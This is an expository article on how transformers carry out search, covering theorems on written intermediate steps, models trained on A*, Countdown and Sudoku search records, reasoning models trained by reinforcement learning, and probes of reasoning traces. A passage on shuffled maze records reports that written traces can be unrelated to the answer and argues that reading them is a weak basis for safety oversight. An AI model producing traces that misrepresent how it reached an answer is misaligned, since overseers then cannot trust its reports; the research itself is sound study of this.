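The theorem closest to the tree example concerns a much harder problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "*x*<sub>1</sub> is true, or *x*<sub>2</sub> is false, or *x*<sub>3</sub> is true". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. Nobody knows an algorithm that does this in polynomial time for all formulas. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) presents a design for a seven-layer transformer that decides every formula up to a chosen size by written trial and error. The transformer assumes a value for a variable, writes down the values that follow, and writes "BackTrack" when it reaches a contradiction.

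Each pass checks the current values against all the clauses at once. Suppose the transcript has set *x*<sub>1</sub> to false and *x*<sub>2</sub> to true. Only the third alternative in the clause above then remains open, so *x*<sub>3</sub> must be true. If some clause had no alternatives left, the current values would contradict the formula. The network represents each clause and each set of values as a list of 0s and 1s, so attention can count the remaining alternatives by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The network then goes down a fixed list of priorities to choose the next token. It writes "SAT" if the values satisfy every clause, "BackTrack" if there is a contradiction and an assumption it can withdraw, and so on.

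A pass in this network does more than a step in the tree example, because it evaluates a candidate in some detail. But it doesn't compare one set of values with another. Rejecting one set and moving on to the next takes many passes.

Pan and colleagues also built the network by translating the design directly into weights, without training. It gave the right answer on all 51 test sets, each with 2,000 formulas of between 4 and 20 variables. The theorem's upper bound is *p* · 2<sup>*p*+1</sup> tokens for *p* variables, or about 42 million for 20 variables. In the tests, the transcripts stayed below 8*p* · 2<sup>0.08*p*</sup> tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables. Most of this reduction comes from the deductions, which settle many variables without a guess. So the work done inside each pass can greatly shorten a written search, even though no single pass carries it out.

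### What the proofs assume

The limit on a single pass is most firmly established for transformers with constant precision. A circuit in AC<sup>0</sup> provably cannot tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, so writing intermediate tokens certainly makes these transformers more powerful. With logarithmic precision, the advantage depends on conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has ruled out that TC<sup>0</sup> contains every problem solvable in polynomial time, although hardly anyone expects this.

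The constructions also differ from real models. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision grow with the logarithm of the total length, which is enough to keep track of positions. They also assume simplified attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, and slightly change how each layer rescales its inputs. These choices are probably not essential, since Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they can write. Li and colleagues use constant precision but need a different network for each input length. Pan and colleagues need a larger network for formulas with more variables.

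The assumption about length is the most important one in practice. A real model has a limited context window, so it cannot process an arbitrarily long transcript all at once. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably infeasible. The theorems also assume that the model always writes the correct next token. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of error, only about 37% of 1,000-step transcripts would be error-free, although a search that checks its results could recover from some errors.

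Training may also fail to find weights for something a transformer can compute. The upper limits apply to every set of weights, including those that training produces. The constructions show only that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal state that this doesn't mean a model can learn them.

Li and colleagues tested whether small transformers could learn to use written steps. One task was to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Some models saw only the final answer during training, while others learned to write out the result after each rearrangement. A third group served as a control. It had to predict the same intermediate results but could not read them back as input, so it had the extra information without the extra serial computation. Only the models that wrote out their steps did well. The others mostly scored around 20%, which is what guessing among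 five options would give.

The researchers supplied the written steps in this experiment, though, so it shows that models can learn a procedure from worked examples, not that they would discover one. When Pan and colleagues trained models on written-out 3-SAT searches, the models did well on the sizes they had seen but much worse on formulas with more variables. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) identify another obstacle: textbooks print finished proofs and leave out the failed attempts that led to them. A model that imitates such texts sees few steps like the one from node 5 back to node 2.

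### Whether the rule already contains the search

The rule in the tree example, "Go to the first unvisited child, or else return to the parent", is the depth-first search algorithm written as an instruction. Someone who found this rule inside a network and asked what it would do in a loop could predict the search. Whether a single pass searches is a separate question. An inspector who examined one step for candidates, evaluations and comparisons would find a few lookups and would be right to report that the step does not search.

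A stricter critic might say that the step from 1 to 3 does compare candidates, since it skips 2 and picks 3. A small change to the rule removes even this. The new rule looks only at the last two numbers in the transcript. If the process has just come down to a node, the rule writes that node's first child. If it has just come back up from a child, the rule writes the next child in the list. When there is no such child, it writes the parent. The transcript is the same as before, but each step now reads off a single entry and considers no alternatives. (Two numbers are enough memory for a tree. In a graph where several routes lead to the same node, the process would need a longer record to avoid going in circles.)

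The person who wrote the rule didn't do the searching in advance either, unlike the designer of a bottle cap. The rule works on trees its author has never seen, and the author doesn't need to know where the goal is, because the process locates it while running.

The objection also fails for some other networks, because their weights need not contain a search algorithm. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem covers every Turing machine, including a universal one, which reads a description of another machine and imitates it. A transformer that simulates a universal machine has weights that only carry out the instructions in its prompt, so whether it sorts a list or searches a tree depends on the prompt. Someone who had only the weights could understand every operation in them and still not know whether the next run would be a search.

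## Models trained on written-out searches

The networks in the proofs have hand-designed weights. A transformer can also learn to write out a search from examples, as long as the examples include the failed attempts that textbooks leave out. Search programs can generate any number of such examples because they can record every step they take.

### How a search becomes text

In *Beyond A\** (2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues recorded the steps of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. For each cell it discovers in a maze, A\* counts the steps taken from the start and estimates the steps left to the goal, ignoring walls. It then explores the cell with the smallest sum of these two numbers.

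The record needs two kinds of entry. "Create" puts a newly discovered cell on the list of cells to explore, and "close" takes a cell off the list and explores it. Each entry gives the cell's coordinates and its two numbers. In a small maze with its start at (0, 2) and its goal at (1, 0), the record looks like this:

| Tokens | What A\* does |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | Lists the start: 0 steps taken, an estimated 3 to go |
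| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Explores the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Lists its only open neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Explores that cell |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | Lists one new neighbour |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Lists another, with the same sum |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Explores the first of the two |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | Lists the goal |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | Reaches the goal and stops |

The path comes next, as a list of cells. There is no token for backtracking. When a route turns out badly, the next "close" entry is for a cell elsewhere in the maze that an earlier entry listed.

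As in any language model, training teaches the network to predict the next token, here each token of the record and the path, given a description of the maze. Lehnert and colleagues designed the format so that the preceding text always contains enough information to predict the next token. Even so, a pass can require more computation here than the lookups in the seven-node tree. To write a "close" entry, the network has to find the smallest sum among all the cells still on the list, so it compares candidates within a pass, using scores written in earlier passes.

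### Learning to imitate A\*

Lehnert and colleagues trained models of 15 to 175 million parameters from scratch, some on the record of A\*'s search and the path, others on the path alone. For more than 90% of the test mazes, the models trained on records reproduced A\*'s output exactly, though it was often thousands of tokens long. The models trained on paths alone needed a large training set to match the weakest of these. With 100,000 examples or fewer they did much worse, and even the smallest model trained on records beat much larger ones trained on paths alone. In the tests on bigger mazes, though, a model got credit if any of 64 attempts contained a shortest path, so those scores overstate what a single attempt achieves.

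The advantage was smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The models faced 200 new puzzles:

| Training text | Parameters | Solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Search records | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Search records, then three rounds of shortening | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
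| Solutions only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Search records | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Solutions only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

At 175 million parameters, writing out the search helped the model find the best solution more often but did not help it solve more puzzles. Most of these puzzles evidently don't require a written search.

Lehnert and colleagues produced Searchformer by training a model in rounds to write shorter search records. In each round, the model wrote 32 records for each training puzzle, and the researchers kept the shortest one if it led to an optimal solution and was shorter than the original. They then trained the model further on the records they had kept. After three rounds, on puzzles that Searchformer solved optimally, its records were on average 26.8% shorter than A\*'s.

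A shorter record doesn't necessarily mean less search overall. The version of A\* that produced the training data broke ties at random, so some records were short only because the right option happened to come first. A model trained on the short records can learn to recognize that option, and the recognition happens inside a forward pass.

The length of the records limits the method. The records can grow exponentially with the length of the solution, and those in these experiments were already longer than the sequences used to train large language models such as Llama 2.

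### Learning from searches that fail

A\* always finds a shortest path if there is one. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used much less reliable searches on the number game Countdown, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In one example, the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target is 18. The search tries five operations on the starting numbers and labels each result. It then tries five more operations on each of these results in turn. Finally, it returns to the first of the 25 new results, where the numbers 30 and 12 remain, and finds that 30 − 12 = 18. Three of the 31 operations in the text belong to the solution.

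The text records the current numbers, the target, each move to another branch and each check against the target. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left out the scores that the search programs used to decide which branches to visit, so a model trained on the text has to make those judgements inside its forward passes.

The training set contained written-out searches for 500,000 problems, produced by twelve search strategies. Some strategies went deep into one branch first, and others covered each level before the next. Only 57% of the searches succeeded. A model with 250 million parameters, trained from scratch on these searches, solved 51% of new problems, while the same kind of model trained on correct solutions to all 500,000 problems solved 26%. The search-trained model did better even though it had seen fewer solutions and made about two arithmetic errors per search.

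Gandhi and colleagues then used a method called STaR, in which the model attempts the training problems and trains on its successful searches. Three rounds raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short searches raised it by about 6. The improved models also solved 36% of a sample of training problems on which the original search had failed. A different strategy among the twelve might have solved those problems, so this result is weak evidence that the models found new methods of search. Better evidence is that they solved about 4% of the problems that none of the twelve strategies could solve.

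Schultz and colleagues (2024) trained models to play board games such as chess by writing out a tree of possible moves before choosing one.

A model trained to predict every token of a failed search also learns to make the mistakes in it. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with training examples that consist of the beginning of a correct solution, one wrong step, and a special token that means "go back". The model isn't trained to predict the wrong step, so it learns to recognize the mistake but not to make it.

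When the trained model runs, ordinary code samples *N* possible next steps and keeps those without the "go back" token as candidates. It takes √*N* of the others, removes the last step from each, and samples again, for a fixed number of rounds. It then outputs the candidate with the highest score, which is based on the probability the model assigns to the text. Yang and colleagues report an accuracy gain of more than 40% on Countdown over training on solutions alone.

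The method only partly internalizes search, although they describe it as doing so. The model proposes steps, detects dead ends and supplies the scores, while the outside code stores the candidates, undoes steps and makes the final choice.

### One long search or many short attempts

The comparison in *Stream of Search* is uneven because one model writes a long search and the other writes a short answer. The second model could make many attempts with the same amount of computation. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using equal computation in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They trained one set of small models on depth-first searches and another on correct solutions only. The second set answered each puzzle several times, and a puzzle counted as solved if any answer was right. This rule is reasonable for puzzles because a program can easily check the answers.

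Models trained on written-out searches did worse than models trained on solutions at Countdown but better at Sudoku, partly because of the quality of the searches in the training data. The depth-first program solved only 57% of the Countdown problems, and the model that imitated it made similar mistakes and solved much the same problems. Increasing that model from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help. The models trained on solutions did improve with size, and the original one needed no more than ten attempts for most of the problems it could solve. For Sudoku, the training searches succeeded on about 98% of the puzzles, so they were worth imitating.

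The depth of the puzzles also matters. A Countdown solution has three operations, whereas the Sudoku puzzles had about 60 empty cells. A model that answers a Sudoku directly must get every cell right, and if it starts over, it loses whatever it got right before. A model that writes out its search can go back and change only the part that failed.

Qin and colleagues also found that the written searches were longer than necessary. When they left the last step of each branch out of the Countdown training texts, the search-trained model became about as good as the one that made many attempts. The search-trained model could apparently work out that step internally, so writing it down had wasted computation. This fits the evidence that single passes can look a few steps ahead.

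After reinforcement learning, the search-trained Countdown model solved nearly 70% of problems, far more than the program it had learned from. The other model came to solve just over 40% on its first attempt, but its answers became so similar that further attempts added little. Supervised training on searches may therefore be most useful as a starting point for a model to develop its own method.

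### A search that a model could not learn

In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), training on written-out searches failed almost completely. The task was a kind of cryptarithm, a puzzle in which symbols stand for digits. Each puzzle shows several coded equations, and the solver has to work out which digit or operation each symbol stands for and whether the numbers are written backwards. No single equation reveals the code, so the solver has to find a code that fits them all. A backtracking program solved 71% of the puzzles.

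The study fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on written versions of the search. Accuracy stayed between 1% and 7% across eleven designs for the text, even with reinforcement learning and self-training. The same approach brought accuracy to at least 99% on four easier tasks, such as converting units.

In 7,566 lines checked from 100 of the model's attempts, the most common kind of line that ruled out a candidate always had correct arithmetic, but its conclusion followed from that arithmetic only 35% of the time. In one case the model wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, the digit it needed, but then concluded that nothing matched and dropped the candidate.

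This failure has been called "verdict-as-token". In the training texts, the phrase that rules out a candidate appears only where it is correct. The model can learn to write the phrase in places that look right without learning what justifies it. Teacher forcing hides the problem during training. When the model runs on its own, one false verdict can make it discard the right answer, and everything it writes afterwards builds on the error.

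The author argues that the deeper cause is the lack of a guess-free, step-by-step derivation for a model to imitate. A procedure that used only steps the model could reliably perform, without guessing, solved 1 of 659 puzzles. To test this explanation, the author trained models on the same puzzles with all or half of the digit code revealed. Accuracy rose from 3% to 57% with the full code, but only to 5% with half. The test used only 42 puzzles, and revealing the code makes the task much easier in every respect, so it can't show that the need to search was the only obstacle.

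The broad claim in the paper's title doesn't fit the other results, in which models learned written searches for mazes, Countdown and Sudoku. The cryptarithm results come from one benchmark and single training runs, with a limit of 7,680 tokens per answer. According to the paper, the winner of the competition that supplied the puzzles made written search short enough to work on cryptarithms by having a model memorize 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols, each with a list of possible solutions. The model then wrote out a depth-first search through the solutions it remembered.

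### Searches copied from the wrong maze

A model can write out a search and give a correct answer without getting the answer from the search. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. The group trained models with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes, each paired with its correct path and a record of an A\* search through it. They then trained other models on the same mazes and paths but shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different one.

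The table shows how often the models found a valid path. All three trained on the same kind of loop-free maze, and the last column shows results on cave-like mazes with loops.

| Training text | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct records | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Shuffled records | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

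The models trained on shuffled records still wrote a search before each answer, but none of these searches was valid. In a second experiment, on mazes with randomly placed walls, models trained on shuffled records reached 89% accuracy, compared with 56% for models trained on correct records.

These mazes therefore don't require a correct written search, and the improvement over solutions alone can't simply be credited to the search in the text. If a model has learned the shuffled records well, its written search contains no information about the maze it is solving, so it can't carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. The network must then work out the path inside its layers, either before the first step or while it writes the path. This is possible in principle. The loop-free mazes have about 450 open cells, so a network that doubled its reach with every layer, as in the graph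 experiments of Saparov and colleagues, would need about nine layers to cover them. It is unknown whether the maze models do anything like this, because the experiments measured only their outputs.

It is harder to explain why an irrelevant record helps so much. The record may give the network more positions to compute in, as filler tokens did for GPT-6 Astra on mathematics. The records may also teach general facts about mazes, such as which cells are adjacent. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the intermediate tokens act as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not people can understand them. Training a model with rows of dots in place of the records would help distinguish these explanations.

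None of this shows that the models trained on correct records ignore what they write. When such a model found a path through a familiar kind of maze, its written search was valid 98% of the time. The experiment also compares separately trained models, which can reach similar accuracy in different ways. A more direct test would change a search while a model is writing it and see whether the path changes too. The validity check is also strict, since one missing "create" entry among thousands of tokens can make the whole search invalid. A model that skipped a step it could do internally, as Qin and colleagues' models learned to do, would fail the check.

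The link between search and answer weakened on mazes that needed longer searches than those in training. In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on searches of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens and tested it on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500. It found a path in only 16% of them, and about half of those successes came with an invalid search. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers also weakened this link in the model trained on correct records for mazes with random walls. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct answers with a valid search fell from 81% to 43%.

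Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that the length of the written search is a poor indicator of how hard a problem is. This holds for unfamiliar mazes, where the length of the model's search had almost no correlation with that of A\*. On the kind of maze the model had trained on, however, the rank correlation was 0.98, so the model almost always wrote longer searches for harder mazes.

In other tasks, the content of the written steps matters. In Li and colleagues' rearrangement task, for example, only the models that could read back their intermediate results did well. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* reports a similar contrast in a task about rules for changing eight-bit strings. Training on handwritten texts that stated the rule without showing how to find it led to about 5% accuracy, while training on the model's own successful attempts led to 68%. However, the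 handwritten texts' unfamiliar style may have done as much harm as their lack of a search, because the model never used some of their formats when it answered on its own.

Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that intermediate tokens can lack a meaning people can interpret, not that they always do. They conclude that relying on reading these tokens for safety is unwise, and recommend checking the model's solutions and decisions independently. Their results support caution about any model whose written search nobody has tested. For a model like the one trained on correct records, a program can at least check every written step against the maze, but nobody can yet do this for reasoning in ordinary language.

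## Search in the traces of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

The maze and Countdown models learned to imitate searches that programs had written. Reasoning models can also learn to search without such examples. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own attempts at a problem, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model can write whatever helps it reach the right one, including checks and retries.

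### How a reward for answers lengthens the trace

The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company took a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and trained it on mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check. A response earned one reward for a correct answer and another for marking its reasoning as separate from its answer. Neither reward depended on the content or length of the reasoning.

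For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and training compared the reward of each one with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and counting only the reward for correctness, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response shares the same advantage, including tokens that contributed nothing to the answer.

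Reinforcement learning makes a model check its answers more often if responses that contain a check succeed more often. Suppose a first attempt is right 40% of the time. A check catches half of the wrong answers and leads to a second attempt, which is also right 40% of the time. Responses with the check then succeed in 40% + 60% × 50% × 40% = 52% of cases. Training reinforces both the check and the second attempt, so responses get longer even though the reward doesn't depend on length. If the check mostly made the model drop correct answers, the same training would make checking less frequent.

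DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its responses grew steadily longer. DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" hardly occurred at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one trace, the model stops partway through some algebra, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and returns to the original equation. It then squares both sides, as it did at the start of its first attempt.

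These word counts are weak evidence of search. The list includes "but" and "however", which occur in any argument, and a longer response contains more of every word. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the longer reasoning solely to the model's own adaptation, but DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length around step 8,200. Both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so the late rise in "wait" may partly reflect the new limit.

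DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1, its publicly released model, on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, so the style of the model's traces comes partly from imitation.

### What the base model already does

The same training helps some base models much more than others. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues applied it to two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number game Countdown (*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, 2025). Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%.

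Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the traces: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rarely backtracked. They explain the gap by noting that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviours that appear in successful attempts.

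To test this, they first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown attempts that another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written to display chosen behaviours. Reinforcement learning then brought Llama up to Qwen's level or above. It strengthened backtracking and verification, while subgoals and backward chaining became rarer. Fine-tuning Llama on empty reasoning, or on placeholder tokens of the same length, left it at 30% to 35%, so the extra tokens alone did not help. As with the shuffled maze records, a trace could be useful for training without being correct. Attempts that showed the right behaviours but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

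The experiment is good evidence that a model's initial behaviours affect what it gains from reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that those behaviours are necessary, because the training lasted only 250 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, and "wait" became common only late in that run. A behaviour that a model shows once in a thousand responses may need more training to become common.

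The study also gives a reason to distrust counts of such behaviours. Early in training, Qwen wrote out checks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried combinations without comment until one worked. A count of written verifications would have fallen even though the search continued.

Studies also differ in how they count behaviours such as backtracking. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) uses a judge model to count every instance of backtracking in a trace. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts each behaviour at most once per response, so a trace that backtracks ten times would score one for backtracking instead of ten.

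### New solutions or likelier ones

If reinforcement learning strengthens what a base model already does, it may not enable the model to solve anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* responses is correct.

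The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

A trained model can outscore its base model on a single attempt but fall behind when both get many attempts. For example, a base model might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training might change these rates to 90% and zero. The average score for a single attempt then rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 128 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 72% chance of solving the second, for an average of 86%. The trained model solves only the first, for an average of 50%.

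Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, but makes it lose the ability to produce some rare ones. To check whether the base models had merely guessed, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems those models could solve. On GSM8K, a benchmark of elementary math, the base model had answered 25 such problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one response reasoned correctly. They also found that the base models assign reasonable probabilities to the trained models' traces. By contrast, models trained on a stronger model's traces could solve problems they could not solve before.

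*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a curriculum, which arranges problems by difficulty. The two positions may be closer than they look, because a solution can be new even when all of its steps are familiar. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. The model would complete the solution about once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts, too rarely for any realistic test to detect. If training raised the success rate for each step to 99%, it would succeed about 61% of the time. Training on this problem alone could not achieve that, because the model would almost never earn a reward, but training on shorter problems with the same kinds of steps might.

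The results of Yue and colleagues therefore apply best to the training they examined, on open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They suggest that training at larger scale, or with many rounds of interaction, could go further. Their measure also leaves out the work of choosing among responses. If a base model gives a correct answer once in a hundred attempts, that answer is useful only if something can pick it out from the other 99. A trained model more often finds the answer in a single trace, which includes any failed attempts and checks.

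### When a retry beats a fresh attempt

A model that retries within one trace can read its failed attempts, whereas independent attempts have no access to one another. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help*, work out when this gives an advantage. In their theory, the model writes a complete attempt, comments on where it went wrong, and tries again. Each comment flags one step as a mistake and makes the model less likely to repeat it:

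new score = original score − *η* × (number of times flagged).

The score determines how likely the model is to take the step, and *η* sets how strong the effect is. Each flag multiplies the step's likelihood relative to the alternatives by *e*<sup>−*η*</sup>.

How much a comment on a failed attempt helps depends on which mistake it flags. Suppose a problem has 20 steps, each with two options, only one of which is right. An independent attempt that guesses at every step succeeds about once in a million times. If each comment identifies the first wrong step, and one flag is enough to rule out that option, every failure settles one more step and the model needs at most 21 attempts. If the comment rules out only the last step of a failed attempt, nearly all the other wrong combinations remain.

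Wolf and colleagues prove a version of this result with weaker requirements. The comment only has to find the first mistake with some fixed probability, and only after the model has made that mistake several times. The number of attempts needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the number of options per step. But if the comments flag only mistakes in the second half of an attempt, the model's chance of getting the first step right does not improve for at least 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> attempts, where *n* is the number of steps. With 20 steps, that is 1,024 attempts. Encouragement is riskier than criticism because making a wrong step more likely always lowers the chance of success.

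The theory assumes that the process stops as soon as a correct solution appears, but a real model has to recognize that it has found one. It also assumes that the model never returns to a line of reasoning it has rejected. Wolf and colleagues found that current reasoning models do return to rejected lines, sometimes in loops, and that these loops account for many of their failures.

Wolf and colleagues planted single errors in chains of arithmetic, and a small Qwen model identified the exact step in a substantial share of cases. This may be easier than finding a mistake in one's own reasoning about a hard problem. They also took traces that small versions of DeepSeek-R1 had written for AIME 2025 problems, cut them off roughly every thousand tokens, and had the model finish from each cut. The share of correct endings generally rose along successful traces, with some reversals, but stayed low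 and erratic along failed ones. Most self-corrections made little difference, some lowered the chance of success, and a few raised it sharply, so counting how often a model writes "wait" doesn't distinguish helpful corrections from harmful ones.

Prompts can make the exploration more systematic. Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Unsolvable*, gave Qwen3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 100 very hard trip-planning problems, along with different kinds of solved examples. The table shows how many problems each model solved:

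| Examples in the prompt | Qwen3, no reasoning mode | Qwen3, reasoning mode | Claude 3.7, no reasoning mode | Claude 3.7, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems and answers only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Step-by-step solutions without backtracking | 0 | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| Depth-first searches | 0 | 30 | 3 | 40 |

Worked examples and the reasoning mode each helped little without the other. Most of the gain came from seeing steps of any kind. Examples of search with backtracking added 6 solved problems for Qwen3, which could be chance, and 14 for Claude. On another hard problem, choosing a small set of nodes that touches every connection in a graph, Claude again did best with depth-first examples, but Qwen3 never solved more than 2 of 100, because a written example of search doesn't help a model that can't carry out the individual steps.

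### Whether the answer is there before the trace

The search in a trace would make no difference if the model had already worked out its answer before it started to write. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have this kind of advance knowledge by training probes on the hidden states at each point in a trace to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. The traces came from Qwen3-32B and from a Qwen2.5-7B model that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on 12 kinds of task. (An earlier version of the paper was called *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, and a different team wrote *The Depth Ceiling*.)

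In one task, the model had to say whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. With one digit still to count, the probe was right 51% of the time for both models, no better than guessing between the two answers. Right after the last digit, its accuracy rose to 97% for the trained model and 94% for Qwen3-32B. In another task, the model had to decide whether two nodes of a graph lie on the same cycle, and the probe could read the answer only after the trace had followed a complete path or cycle.

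For general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the trace, though less accurately than the model could answer without written reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe this early signal as a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a plan. They used it to let Qwen3-32B skip reasoning on 16% of common-sense questions, as part of a scheme that lowered average accuracy across all the tasks by 0.03 percentage points.

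For tasks with many dependent steps, the trace carries the computation. Xu and colleagues conclude more broadly that these models have no precise overall plan, but the counting task doesn't support a conclusion that broad. A person counting digits has a plan, which is to count them all, even though they don't know the result until the end. The probes test whether a model has the outcome in advance, and a model can have a procedure without having the outcome.

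### Search trees from a board game

A trace can also contain a search that has little effect on the model's choice. The most detailed study of this is *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which 27 models played four-in-a-row against one another on a board of four rows and nine columns. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorized good play.

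Many companies show only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 9,696 traces from the 14 entrants with complete traces. GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree, with the player's candidate moves on the first level, the opponent's replies on the second, and so on. It included only moves stated explicitly in the trace. On 140 traces that a person had also transcribed, GPT-5's tree matched the person's exactly 75% of the time, and its mistakes were usually small.

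Models with larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B played at medium and high reasoning effort, and the high setting produced larger trees and a higher win rate. Since the weights were identical, the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement. The larger tree may not be the reason, because a higher setting also leaves more room to read the board and check for threats.

The trees were broad but shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.00 to 3.48 moves across models. Earlier research estimated that human players look 4 to 6 moves ahead, with experts looking further ahead. The comparison is loose because that research inferred depth from people's moves, while Chen and colleagues counted what models wrote down, and a model may also look ahead inside a forward pass. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but greater depth made no difference after controlling for the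 number of first moves considered.

Chen and colleagues then asked which parts of a tree best predict the move the model plays. They scored board positions with a formula that counts pieces near the centre and unblocked lines of two, three or four, and compared several ways of using the scores. A *full-tree* player scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming each side chooses its best option. A *myopic* player scores only the position right after each candidate move. Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5, but the trace includes a reply that would reduce it to −3. Move B leads to a position worth 2, and the trace includes no reply to it. The full-tree player picks B and the myopic player picks A.

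The myopic player gave the better prediction for all 13 entrants with enough data. On turns when only one of the two predicted the actual move, the myopic player was right 1,236 times and the full-tree player 512 times. Earlier research had found the opposite for people. Chen and colleagues also fitted a mixture of the two, with a weight *γ* from 0 (fully myopic) to 1 (full tree). With a more general scoring formula, *γ* was 0 for ten of the 13 entrants and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the others.

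Even a "myopic" formula takes some future consequences into account when it counts unblocked lines of three, because each one threatens a win on the next turn. The first level of the trees is also informative. For models that considered only a few moves, knowing which moves they considered made the final choice much easier to predict. Much of the decision in those models therefore happens when the network generates candidates, before they are compared in the trace.

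### Removing parts of the search

A correlation between trees and moves can't show that the written search causes the choice. Chen and colleagues therefore deleted paragraphs from traces, fed the rest back to the model, and made it choose a move immediately. They always removed the paragraphs that stated the final decision, so that the model could not repeat it. For Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, one of three models they examined, removing only those paragraphs changed the move 2.1% of the time.

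| Also removed | From the branch of the chosen move | From the largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| The whole branch | 32.0% | 1.2% |
| Everything except paragraphs about the model's own first move | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| The same, but with some deeper paragraphs restored | 3.7% | 1.7% |

The written search influences the choice, since deleting the analysis of the chosen move changed the result far more often than deleting another branch. But even without that analysis, the model chose the same move 68% of the time. It may have relied on the description of threats that remained at the start of the trace, or found the move again inside its layers.

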